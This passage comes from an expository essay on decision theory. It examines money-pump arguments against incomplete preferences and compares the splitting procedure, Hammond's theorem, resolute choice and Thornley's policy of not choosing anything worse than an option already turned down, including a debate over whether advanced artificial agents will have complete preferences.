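An agent that habitually takes the soured option can predict that it will lose in the dual-souring pump whichever branch it takes. Combined with the agent's preferences, this habit produces a cycle in which the agent takes A− over B, B over B−, B− over A, and A over A−. The other two habits are safe because they extend the agent's preferences to a complete ranking without cycles. The agent then behaves as if it had complete preferences, even though it still finds A and B hard to compare.

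Bradley's *Pick the sugar* describes a similar proposal by Sarah Moss, in which making a decision involves identifying with one of the complete rankings the agent's attitudes leave open. An agent that keeps to the same ranking avoids the loss. But as Gustafsson objects, having a habit of keeping to it, or expecting to do so, does not make it irrational to choose differently at a gap.

### Solving the tree once for each possible choice

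Rabinowicz proposed a method that needs neither probabilities nor habits. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls it a splitting procedure. Whenever backward induction reaches a tie or a gap, the agent splits the problem into parts, each assuming a different choice at that node. It solves each part and then picks the solution it likes best.

The single-souring pump has two parts, one for each option at node 2. If the agent would take B there, the first choice is between A and B, and both are solutions. If the agent would take A−, the only solution is to keep A. The agent may therefore plan to end up with A or B, but not A−. The dual-souring pump has four parts.

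| Assumed choice at node 2 | Assumed choice at node 3 | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A− | B− | A− or B− |
| A− | A | A |
| B | B− | B |
| B | A | A or B |

A− and B− are solutions of one part, but A and B eliminate them in the final comparison. The procedure also lets the agent refuse the fee in the Precaution Money Pump. The solutions there are A, A− and B, and A eliminates A−. Precautionary backward induction requires the agent to pay because of what it *might* do later, whereas splitting lets it count on making the later choices that suit its plan.

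If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and the tree has no chance nodes, splitting never selects a dominated option. Any option that nothing else in the tree beats is a solution of at least one part, so it remains available to rule out worse options. This can fail without transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It can take Z at once or go on to a choice between X and Y. It would take X at the second node, so it compares Z with X and may take Z, even though it prefers Y, which was also available. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that splitting therefore doesn't protect every agent with acyclic preferences, and adds a further rule, dynamic strong maximality, to fix this.

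Even with transitive preferences, an agent needs something to keep it to its plan. Suppose it accepts the first trade in order to get B. At node 2 it has no "positive reason for deviation", in Rabinowicz's phrase, but no positive reason to take B either. If it solves the rest of the tree afresh, A− and B are both solutions. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argues that an agent can combine foresight with adjusting its preferences to a plan. This "wise choice", as he calls it, requires giving up the separability of preferences, so the agent's preference at node 2 can depend on more than the options still available.

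### When the menu grows

The difficulty comes from how maximality responds to a larger menu. Two conditions, which the economist Amartya Sen labeled α and β, describe how choices from different menus should fit together:

- α: an option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when the menu loses other options.
- β: if two options are both acceptable on a menu and the menu grows, either both stay acceptable or neither does.

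Complete and transitive preferences satisfy both conditions. Maximality with preferential gaps satisfies α but violates β, because adding A to a menu of A− and B rules out A− but leaves B acceptable. In the single-souring pump, an agent rejects A− at node 1, where it sees the larger menu, but may take A− at node 2, where it sees the smaller one.

Breaking β doesn't always lead to trouble. In *Rational choice*, an agent is rational if its own choices can never lead it through a tree to an outcome it would reject when choosing directly from all the tree's outcomes. Its preferences fail this test if the full menu can be covered by smaller, possibly overlapping menus, each of which lets the agent take something it would reject from the full menu.

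The paper gives a pattern of choices with the same structure as the choices from A, A− and B. This pattern violates β but passes the test. When A, A− and B are split into smaller menus, at least one menu must contain A, and the agent will not take A− from a menu that includes A. The agent therefore has a safe branch, which in the single-souring pump is to keep A. The four options of the dual-souring pump fail the test because they can be split into a menu of A− and B and a menu of A and B−, and the agent might take a soured option from either.

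An agent that fails has a reason to limit its own later options. *Rational choice* describes someone who always takes the larger of two amounts of wine but, given every available amount, wants exactly one glass. At a party where the host offers one glass and then a second, this person ends up with none or two. If they are foresighted, they will accept the host's offer to limit them to one. Similarly, by the paper's standard of foresight, our agent should prefer receiving A outright to entering the dual-souring tree, even though A is available in the tree. This standard is demanding, because with even chances at every node the tree averages 11.5 and 7.5, and an agent that compares averages has no preference between that and A.

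### Three requirements that conflict

The dual-souring pump shows that an agent with gaps like these cannot satisfy maximality and separability together with a third requirement, that no permitted series of choices ends in something worse than another series would have brought. The agent has to go to either node 2 or node 3, and maximality and separability permit it to take the soured option at both. Whichever node it goes to, a permitted choice can therefore leave it with a dominated option. An agent that always takes the B option never ends up with a dominated one, but the third requirement still fails because maximality and separability permit the choices that lead there.

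Bradley discusses the same conflict using Brian Hedden's holiday puzzle. On Monday, you put $50 in one of two boxes. One box contains a ticket for a safari, and the other a ticket for a scuba-diving holiday. On Tuesday, you take one of the boxes. You don't prefer either holiday to the other, even when $50 is added to one of them, so it seems you may take either box. But taking the box without the money seems irrational, because you could have put the money in that box.

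On Bradley's reading, Peterson and Elga would deny that rational preferences can have gaps, and Hedden would accept that you may take the box without the money. Bradley rejects both responses and denies that a choice is permissible just because it is maximal. His solution builds on a suggestion by Ruth Chang.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived complete preferences from a requirement that choices be consistent across decision trees. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post with a summary that Hammond praised, lists three premises for this part of the result:

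- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same outcomes available, the agent's rule must permit the same outcomes in both.
- Consistency: what the rule permits at a node does not depend on how the agent got there.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree.

The framework also assumes that the rule always permits at least one option. Hammond proved that such an agent's choices maximize a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking satisfies independence, so mixing each of two prospects with a third in the same proportions never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Adding a continuity premise yields expected utility theory.

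The single-souring pump shows why the premises exclude gaps. A direct choice from A, A− and B offers the same outcomes as the tree. Maximality permits only A and B in the direct choice, so by consequentialism an agent facing the tree may end up with A or B but not A−. It can reach B only by making the first trade, so that trade must be permitted. But by consistency, an agent that has made the trade may take either A− or B, since it may take either when they are the only options. It may therefore end up with A−, which the direct choice does not permit. The same reasoning on other menus yields condition β, and a similar argument yields α. An agent whose choices satisfy both conditions for all finite menus chooses as if from a complete and transitive ranking.

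Gustafsson notes that Hammond's consequentialism is stronger than separability. It requires the tree and the direct choice to permit exactly the same outcomes, so the agent can't satisfy it by cautiously keeping A, since that would rule out B. *Rational choice* requires only that the tree never lead to something the agent would reject in the direct choice, so it allows this caution. A defender of incomplete preferences can reasonably ask what is wrong with a tree that leaves the agent fewer acceptable outcomes, if none of them is dominated.

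Hammond's definition of preference also matters. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022), which updates the theorem, defines preference by which outcomes an agent would regret choosing. The agent weakly prefers Y to Z if it would not regret choosing Y over Z. At least one outcome on any menu must be free of regret, so preferences between pairs are complete by definition. An agent that may take either of two options counts as indifferent between them. The theorem therefore excludes gaps through transitivity, which our agent's preferences violate once its gaps count as indifference.

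In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem shows only that one can *represent* an agent's behavior with complete preferences, not that the agent should have them when it deliberates. Grilo agrees and adds that the result cannot distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones. DiGiovanni's point is correct for an agent that always takes the B option, since its choices fit a complete ranking whatever it thinks about A and B. But Grilo's addition is too strong, because an agent that picks freely between incomparable options behaves differently from an indifferent agent once slightly better or worse versions of those options are available, and the theorem rules out the freely picking agent's pattern of choices.

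### Giving up ordering or independence

Someone who finds Hammond's conclusion too strong could give up either independence or ordering (completeness and transitivity). By the 1980s, many theorists had given up independence to allow common patterns of choice that violate it. Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* that giving up ordering is better, because an agent that keeps ordering without independence becomes incoherent in sequential choices.

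An agent with complete preferences can end up paying to remove one of its own later options. In one familiar pattern, an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of reaching a node where it can choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80 percent chance of $4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Beforehand, it prefers to plan on the gamble, which gives it a 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall, but it foresees that at the node it would take the certain $3,000. It will therefore pay a small enough fee in advance to have that option removed, even though it could have taken the gamble for free.

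An agent that compares average scores on both scales satisfies independence and avoids this conflict. If a plan is acceptable before a chance event, each later step remains acceptable when the agent reaches it. If the agent preferred another choice at a node it might reach, switching to that choice would have made the whole plan better on both scales. The agent may depart from its plan at a gap, but it never has to, given its preferences. In *Decisions Without Ordering*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) also defend independence as protection against a form of Dutch book in sequential choices, and then examine what happens without ordering.

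The dual-souring tree comes from Hammond's reply to Seidenfeld in the same journal volume. It shows that giving up ordering can also harm an agent in sequential choice, by leaving it with a dominated option. Edward McClennen, who also replied, rejects separability. If the agent in the example can carry out a plan against its later preferences, it can take the gamble without paying anyone to remove the alternative.

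*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticizes Hammond's theorem and offers a related argument based on sure losses. For readers who don't think such losses matter, the paper turns to Seidenfeld's argument, which it finds much more persuasive than earlier readers had supposed, though still possible to resist. According to the paper, the critical issue is how to model a future choice between branches when the agent is "indifferent". The choice of model matters a great deal for an agent with gaps in its preferences, which avoids any loss if it follows the splitting procedure and keeps to its plan, but has to pay in some trees if it follows precautionary backward induction. It makes no difference in the $3,000 example, because the agent there has a strict preference at the later node, so a sophisticated chooser can predict the choice exactly and will pay to prevent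 it.

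## Resolute choice, which carries out an adopted plan

Under McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, so it would avoid the fee that the sophisticated agent pays in the $3,000 example. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) first derives ordering and independence from conditions on how an agent should choose over time, then weakens those conditions because they can conflict.

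Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates the theory with an example that Hammond gave in 1976. Someone can try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would rather never start than become an addict, and know that once they have started they will prefer to go on. A naive chooser starts, means to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, despite wanting by then to continue. (AI alignment writers discuss a related idea as "updatelessness". An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even if that information now favors something else.)

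Whether anyone can choose resolutely is disputed. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book, McClennen imagines an entrepreneur who sells a sophisticated agent help in sticking to a plan. The agent buys it, though it would do better in every outcome by providing the service itself for free. Critics reply that the agent has no such free option, because people can make resolutions but will still choose at each later node as if they had just arrived there. On this view, those who try to be resolute end up behaving like myopic choosers.

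McClennen's theory can also keep the candidate with circular preferences from being pumped. In the dean's rearranged scheme, a resolute candidate plans to pay nothing, refuse the associate post and then choose the full professorship over the assistant one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees that resoluteness stops such a pump if the circle is "benign", meaning that at least one option is worth choosing when all are available. In a "vicious" circle, no option is worth choosing, so the candidate has no acceptable plan to carry out. Maximality makes every such circle vicious, so the candidate would need a different rule for choosing from the full menu.

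Even with such a rule, a candidate who carries out the plan must turn down the assistant post at the last offer, despite preferring that post to the full professorship. Gustafsson distinguishes several accounts of how a resolute agent could do this.

| Version | What adopting the plan does | Why the candidate turns down the assistant post |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It guides action, but leaves preferences and options as they were. | He follows the plan although he prefers the assistant post. |
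| Revision | It changes the agent's preferences. | He now prefers the full professorship. |
| Constraint | It removes the agent's other options. | He can no longer take the assistant post. |
| Second-order | It brings in a higher-level preference for steadfastness. | This preference outweighs his preference for the assistant post. |
| Fine-grained | It gives the agent a plan to care about keeping. | He prefers being a full professor who kept his plan to being an assistant professor who dropped it. |

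### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson objects to the counter-preferential version because he thinks an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. If the candidate prefers the assistant post all things considered, turning it down is irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier defended following such plans by comparing the result with what would have happened without the plan. The candidate gets the full professorship for free, whereas without a plan he would have paid for it. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, replies that this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to carry it out. By the last offer, the candidate can take the assistant post for nothing, and he prefers that to carrying out the plan. Abandoning the plan at that point would no longer lead to his paying for the full professorship.

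A more promising defense depends on what counts as the agent's ends. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives the example of the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he eats and can give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win him 100. Neither choice clearly serves his desire for cookies better, so either seems rational. The paper argues that if an agent's ends depend only on its attitudes to outcomes, rationality leaves it considerable freedom in choosing between lotteries. The agent may even choose against its own preference between lotteries, as long as it avoids extreme risks and options that are worse whatever happens.

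In the $3,000 example, an agent that cares only about money could then keep to its plan and take the 80 percent chance of $4,000, though at that node it prefers the certain $3,000. It would save the fee without giving up its unusual preferences. If its preferences between lotteries are instead ends in their own right, it should take the certain $3,000, but paying the fee beforehand also best serves the preferences it has when it pays. The paper concludes that the example does not show the agent's preferences to be irrational on either view.

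This defense does not help the candidate, because the dean's contracts are certain outcomes, not lotteries. The paper itself says that choosing against a preference between outcomes seems irrational. Gustafsson's objection is therefore much stronger against a resolute agent with circular preferences than against one whose preferences violate independence.

### Changing the agent or its options

In the revision version, the candidate faces no conflict at the last offer, because by then he prefers the full professorship. But he escapes the money pump only by giving up one of the preferences that formed the circle, so anyone who defends resolute choice this way concedes the money-pump argument's conclusion.

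Gustafsson also objects that the original tree contains no such escape. Refusing the first offer while changing one's preferences is a different option from merely refusing it, so it needs its own branch. An exploiter, or the agent's circumstances, could then attach a penalty to that branch. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will not take the branch and will face the original pump again.

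The same reply applies to the constraint version. Odysseus can sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these are different options. An agent that could always bind itself without giving anything up would be safe, but the money-pump argument requires only a possible case in which the agent can't bind itself or would lose too much by doing so. Gustafsson also thinks the constraint version misdescribes ordinary planning, since someone who will keep to a plan can usually still abandon it.

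In McClennen's own account, the later self has a reason to cooperate. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. Planning saves resources that the agent values at both times, such as the money it would otherwise spend on binding itself.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, develops resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's successive selves. The later selves could simply obey the first, but other arrangements are possible. In game-theoretic terms, sophisticated choice is the case where the selves do not cooperate. Jaffray argues that they should cooperate because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

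In the least demanding arrangement Jaffray considers, each self need only choose a move that belongs to some undominated plan. This stops money pumps, because paying a fee to return to an earlier position never belongs to such a plan, but it does not prevent every dominated result. Jaffray constructs a problem with chance events in which each of the agent's moves belongs to some undominated plan, but the moves together make up a dominated one. The selves must coordinate more closely to avoid this.

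Cooperation is a good reason to keep a plan when the later self also benefits. By the time the dean's candidate reaches the last offer, he has already saved the small sum, and he keeps it whichever post he takes. He might keep his plan for the sake of similar situations in the future, but in a single run of the scheme he gains nothing more by keeping it.

### Caring about the plan

On the second-order version, the candidate still prefers the assistant post, but a higher-level preference for steadfastness outweighs that preference. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's *overall* preferences. If steadfastness matters to the candidate, those preferences should already include it, so a second level is unnecessary.

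This leads to the fine-grained version, in which an outcome includes how the agent reached it. The full professorship reached by keeping to a plan is then a different outcome from the same professorship reached another way. This could make the original pumps impossible, because an outcome that includes facts about one decision tree cannot simply appear in another.

Gustafsson accepts that outcomes should include everything the agent cares about, but he denies that it is rational to care about just anything. John Broome argues that without some limits on what an agent may rationally care about, the requirements of rationality would have no force. The candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and Gustafsson agrees with Broome that merely having decided to do something is no reason to do it.

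Perhaps the candidate cares about avoiding exploitation rather than keeping plans. This preference only has to make him refuse to pay at the first offer, when he has no sunk costs to ignore. Gustafsson replies that after refusing, the candidate can no longer be exploited, so he would follow his ordinary preferences and take the associate post. He can therefore foresee at the outset that he will not keep the full professorship for free. Paying for it is bad because he could have had it for nothing, but he will give up that chance anyway. Gustafsson concludes that it would be irrational to let the chance count against paying.

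In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) gives a case where it seems reasonable to care about what could have happened but didn't. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either. The coin lands heads, so Abigail is to get the treat. The mother now prefers giving it to Abigail over tossing again, because Benjamin has already had his chance. If she looked only at her remaining options, she would seem to face the original choice again, with a reason to toss again.

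Machina thinks past risks can matter in this way more generally. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes him describing a risk that did not materialize as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not as irrelevant. He therefore objects to arguments that agents who violate independence will choose inconsistently over time. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he thinks such arguments assume a dynamic version of the separability that these agents reject.

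Gustafsson answers that fairness is part of the outcome. The mother tosses the coin because she wants to treat her children fairly, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. After the toss, the mother chooses between a fair outcome and an unfair one. Her choice depends on the outcomes she can still bring about, so the example doesn't count against separability.

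Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the mother tossed again whenever the first coin favored Abigail, Benjamin's overall chance of getting the treat would be three-quarters and Abigail's only a quarter. They allow two descriptions of the case. The mother's choice depends on the past if outcomes include only who gets the treat, but it depends only on consequences if outcomes also include the children's chances.

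Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three people. The decision maker can give a good to one of them outright or toss a coin between the other two, but whoever wins the toss receives slightly less. Once the coin has landed, giving the whole good to the first person would avoid the small loss. A sophisticated chooser who expected to do that would see no point in tossing. They reply that a fair chance is itself a benefit, and that ignoring the result would destroy it. The decision maker therefore has a reason to follow through and can expect to do so.

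But they do not defend following every plan. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may plan a bet because its odds are known, then learn something that makes them unknown. Bradley and Stefánsson find no lasting benefit the agent would protect by sticking to the bet, and think doing so would mean ignoring what it has learned. The dean's candidate is in a similar position, since taking the assistant post would not undo any benefit his plan has already given someone.

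### Plans across a preference gap

An agent with preference gaps can be resolute without changing its preferences, removing its other options or valuing its plan for its own sake. In the single-souring pump, if the agent plans to accept the first trade and then keep B, it has a preference gap at node 2 between B (14, 6) and A− (9, 9). Keeping B therefore does not go against any of its preferences, so the main objection to counter-preferential resoluteness does not apply.

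The same is true of any plan chosen by maximality in a tree without chance nodes. When the agent adopts the plan, it prefers no available option to the one the plan leads to. Moving through the tree only removes options, so the agent never reaches a node where it prefers another option it could still have. In the dual-souring pump, it can plan to go to node 2 and take B, or go to node 3 and take A. In the Precaution Money Pump, it can plan to refuse all four offers and keep A. It prefers A to the first two offers, A− and A−−, and has a gap between A and each of the last two, B and B−.

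Chance nodes can reintroduce the conflict, as in the $3,000 example, but not for an agent that compares options by their average scores on both scales.

Such an agent can therefore avoid every loss in these pumps by following its plan, without ever acting against a preference. But this does not show that abandoning the plan would be irrational. Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to individual actions, not to a series of them.

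Gustafsson's precaution argument relies on this gap between what the agent may do and what it must do. He holds that the agent must accept B at node 3, whatever it has planned, as long as taking B− at node 4 would not be irrational. He grants that the argument would fail if rationality required a conservative kind of resoluteness, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. But he finds it hard to see what would be irrational about dropping a plan that the agent does not prefer to follow.

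## Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

In 2023 Thornley proposed that an agent with preference gaps can protect itself with a simple policy that can be stated without reference to plans. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down some option X will not choose anything it strictly disprefers to X. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has traded A (10, 10) for B (14, 6) has turned down A. It then refuses to trade B for A− (9, 9), because it prefers A to A−.

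The policy is close to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, a mild form of resoluteness in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He traces it to Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, though he is unsure whether Rabinowicz thinks it irrational to drop such a plan or only thinks that the agent may expect to keep it. If an agent made the first trade without any plan, the Conservative Approach doesn't constrain it, but Thornley's policy still stops it from taking A−. The two rules also differ if the agent planned to keep B and the second offer includes A+ (11, 11). The Conservative Approach then requires it to keep B, while Thornley's policy lets it take either B or A+.

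### The policy in the three pumps

In the single-souring pump, the agent ends up with A or B. In the dual-souring pump, the agent chooses between two branches at node 1 rather than between A and B directly, so "turning down" an option has to include passing up a branch that leads to it. Thornley must intend this, since he holds that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. On this reading, an agent that goes to node 2 has turned down A, so it avoids A− and takes B. An agent that goes to node 3 has turned down B, so it avoids B− and takes A.

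In the Precaution Money Pump, the argument for paying relied on the agent possibly taking B− at node 4. Under the policy, the agent will not take B− there, because it turned down B at node 3. Nor will it take A−− at node 2, because it turned down A− at node 1. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, and neither is worse than A−. Accepting the offer gives the agent A−, which is worse than A. So if rationality requires the policy, precautionary backward induction forbids paying the fee that it would otherwise require.

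If the policy is only a habit, though, it does not prevent the agent from paying at node 1, because the agent has not turned down anything yet. Suppose the agent expects that, if it refuses the first offer, it will take B at node 3 with probability r and otherwise keep A. Refusing then has average scores of 10 + 4r and 10 − 4r, compared with 9 and 9 for A−. The agent prefers to refuse only if r is below one quarter. If it expects to toss a coin at node 3, it has a preferential gap between paying and refusing, and it could pay without breaking the policy.

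Thornley later gave a stronger rule that fixes this problem. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. This rules out A− at node 1, because refusing all four offers leads to A. It also rules out ending with A in the single-sweetening pump, where two trades lead to A+.

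He called this the Caprice Rule. Brian Weatherson had used the name for a rule about choosing with imprecise probabilities, and *Decision making under indeterminacy* also has rules called Caprice and Randomize. A capricious agent that may act on either scale each time it chooses can lose in the single-souring pump, like the undecided agent in Rabinowicz's counter-example, so it needs some way to coordinate its choices over time. *Decision making under indeterminacy* treats this coordination as a separate worry that its account has to resolve. Thornley's rule avoids the problem by applying to whole sequences of trades.

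### Why the policy never requires a choice against preference

Thornley proves that his original policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X at node 1 and then chooses between Y and Z at node 2.

1. The agent foresaw the choice at node 2. Since it went on anyway, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than anything it could have had at node 1.
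2. Suppose the policy now requires a choice against preference. It must then rule out one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leave only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley says that the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

Transitivity alone ensures that the policy never forbids an option while leaving the agent only worse ones, because anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden. The other two assumptions ensure that the agent has at least one permitted option.

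When someone's preferences aren't transitive, the policy can make him choose against them, as it does with the dean's candidate. In the rearranged scheme, he reaches the last offer having turned down the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant post. The policy therefore forbids the assistant post, and he has to take the full professorship. This saves him the small sum, but he prefers the assistant post to the professorship. The Conservative Approach would let him abandon his plan at the last offer, so Gustafsson says it doesn't help against this pump. Thornley's defense of the policy therefore works for preferential gaps but not for circular preferences.

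If the agent doesn't know in advance which options it will face, the policy can forbid all of them. Suppose the agent trades A for B, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A− and A−−. Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both, though the agent should take A−. The same can happen when the agent knows the odds but not the result. Suppose it can give up A for a gamble with a 90 percent chance of A+ and a 10 percent chance of having to choose between A− and A−−. If it would take A− in the bad case, the gamble averages 10.8 on both scales, so the agent prefers it to A. But if the bad case occurs, the policy forbids both options. In trees with chance nodes, a workable version of the policy has to compare whole plans and their probabilities, not just final outcomes.

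Backward induction matters for a similar reason. Suppose the agent can take A, take B, or go on to a choice between A− and B−. If it treats that later choice as a coin toss, going on averages 11 and 7, and the agent has a gap between this average and each of A and B. It may therefore go on, and the policy then forbids both A−, which is worse than A, and B−, which is worse than B. To avoid this, the agent has to foresee that it would have no acceptable option left, which it can't do just by assigning odds to its later choice. The Caprice Rule stops the agent from going on in any case, since each result of doing so is worse than an option it can take right away.

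### How far back the policy reaches

The policy also needs to limit which past refusals count. Suppose the agent chose B over A+ last year, in an unrelated decision, and now must choose between A and A−. If last year's refusal still counts, the policy forbids both. It seems best to count only options that were available in the same decision problem, but where one problem ends and another begins depends partly on how we describe the choices.

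A commenter on Thornley's post worried that the policy amounts to acquiring complete preferences, since an agent that has chosen B over A now acts as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences would eventually become complete in effect, but only once it had turned down, for every pair with a gap, something it prefers to one of the two. In the six-option example, turning down A+ would settle six of the eight gaps, all except those between A+ itself and the two B options. Thornley noted that, depending on the details, the agent might take a very long time to reach full completeness or never reach it.

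Another commenter asked whether an outside observer could tell such an agent from one with complete preferences. Thornley thought so, as long as the observer knows that the agent prefers A+ to A. Suppose the agent picks A over B, later trades A for B, and then refuses to trade B for A+. The first two choices suggest that it has no preference between A and B. If it were indifferent between them, it would take A+, so its refusal shows that its preferences are incomplete.

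### The objection from sunk costs

Gustafsson replied in the comments on Thornley's post that the policy gives up decision-tree separability. He also said the policy was not new, identifying it with the Conservative Approach, which his book criticizes. Thornley answered that he hadn't meant to present it as new. In his view, a major downside of resolute choice is that it sometimes makes agents act against their preferences, which his policy never does.

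Gustafsson grants this about the Conservative Approach in his book. But in the comments he argued, "following Broome and others", that an agent at node 2 has no reason to rule out A−. The agent could have had A earlier, but that should not concern it now, and nothing still available is better than A−. It has lost A whether it takes B or A−, so the loss does not favor either.

Thornley suggested that advanced artificial agents might remember their past decisions better than people do and so find the policy easier to follow. Gustafsson replied that his objection was not about memory, because an agent may remember perfectly that it turned down A and still have no reason to let this affect its choice.

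In the book, Gustafsson applies the same reasoning to node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that planned to keep A did not prefer that plan to one ending in B−. He says it presumably rejected the plan ending in B− only because a plan ending in B was better. At node 4 the agent can no longer get B, so that reason no longer applies. Taking B− would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but he thinks this doesn't affect what is rational at node 4.

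Gustafsson thinks past choices can matter, but only in certain ways. An agent's past choices might help predict its later ones, just as another player's earlier moves in a game may help predict that player's later moves. At a last node, though, the agent has no later choice to predict. An earlier choice can also change how much an option is worth now, as a large lunch makes dinner less appealing. Gustafsson accepts this influence and denies only that the value of dinner depends on a lunch one could have eaten but didn't.

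Elga's Sally faces the same difficulty. When she refuses bet 1, she turns down the chance to hold both bets, which she prefers to holding neither, so Thornley's policy requires her to accept bet 2. But the policy lets her refuse bet 2 when it is the only bet she is offered, and Elga rejects this difference in treatment.

### Whether the agent needs a reason

Calling the policy a case of honoring sunk costs is somewhat misleading. Sunk-cost reasoning usually seems foolish because it makes people choose what they like less, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive and gives up an evening they would enjoy more. Under Thornley's assumptions, his policy never does this, because it affects the agent's choice only when the agent's preferences don't settle it. A critic can still object that the agent has no reason to follow the policy, but not that following it harms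 the agent.

But the policy's harmlessness is not enough reason to adopt it, because always taking A− at node 2 is equally harmless by the preferences the agent has at that node. The two policies differ only when one considers the whole tree, and Gustafsson and his critics disagree about whether the agent at node 2 should consider it.

However, an agent can follow the policy without a special reason. At node 2 it has to take either B or A−, and separability implies only that neither choice is irrational, so the agent may take B for whatever reason. In his book, Gustafsson holds that the Conservative Approach likewise violates separability only if it is treated as a *requirement* of rationality. So if Thornley claims only that an agent may follow the policy, Gustafsson is too quick to say that Thornley gives up separability.

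This weaker claim does not refute Gustafsson's argument. An agent that habitually follows the policy, and uses the Caprice Rule at node 1, gets through the Precaution Money Pump without paying, but its refusal of the first offer is still irrational according to Gustafsson's argument. To reject this conclusion, a critic has to show either that rationality *requires* the agent to avoid B− at node 4 or that one of Gustafsson's other premises is false.

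The case for requiring the policy depends on which trade in a losing sequence is the mistake. In the single-souring pump, Gustafsson blames the first trade, so he also condemns an agent that makes that trade, keeps B and never loses anything. A critic who blames the second trade has to let an unavailable option affect what is rational, but condemns only agents that end up with something worse than they could have had. Both positions have a drawback, though the critic at least finds irrationality only where there is a loss, and the loss was supposed to be what revealed the irrationality.

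Separability may also beg the question against gaps. If A and B were equally good, the agent would prefer B to A− at node 2 and would not need the policy. More generally, in trees without chance nodes, an agent with complete and transitive preferences loses nothing by ignoring its past options. Cases like the dull film, where the person prefers to leave, are therefore weak evidence about what an agent should do when its preferences among the remaining options do not settle the choice. Only agents with gaps need the policy, so accepting separability is a large concession for a defender of gaps and no concession for a defender of completeness.

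This doesn't show that separability is false, or that Gustafsson merely assumes his conclusion. He asks what reason the agent at node 2 has for avoiding A−, which doesn't presuppose that gaps are irrational. The critic might answer that taking A− would complete a sequence that leaves the agent worse off than another sequence would have. Gustafsson would reply that the agent can no longer choose the better sequence. His reply is decisive if reasons for a choice have to come from differences among the options still available. But if rationality also applies to what an agent does over time, the critic has given a reason to avoid A−, and nothing else at node 2 outweighs it.

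### Complete preferences avoid the pumps too

Gustafsson also pointed out that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself motivate the policy, since an agent can avoid them just as well by having complete preferences. Using money pumps as a reason to favor the policy over completeness would assume the point at issue.

Thornley answered that this gets the structure of the argument wrong. The argument he opposes infers that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences because they will not choose dominated options. If they could avoid dominated options by following the policy instead, the inference fails, even if nothing favors the policy over completeness. On this point Thornley seems right. Someone who argues that there is only one way to avoid a loss has to rule out the alternatives, whereas a critic only has to show that another way exists. (The agent may also find the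 policy less intrusive, because it constrains some later choices and leaves the agent's preferences as they are.)

Gustafsson replied that his book does rule out the alternative, because it defends separability as well as relying on it. But that defense is about what is rational, and Thornley's claim was about what artificial agents will do. Ruling out his policy for such agents requires a different principle, that their dispositions to choose at a node will not depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. Thornley found this implausible, partly because the policy is so useful to an agent with gaps. He was willing to grant that an agent at node 2 has no reason to rule out A−, since his claim required only that the agent might do so anyway.

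Gustafsson did not see why artificial agents should be less likely than other agents to ignore options they can no longer reach. Thornley replied that most humans do not ignore such options, and Gustafsson answered that many people may be irrational. This is a fair answer if the question is what rationality requires, but it does not help predict what an agent will do. A designer could build the policy into an agent without settling whether the agent has a reason to follow it.

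## Dynamic strong maximality and its unexploitability theorems

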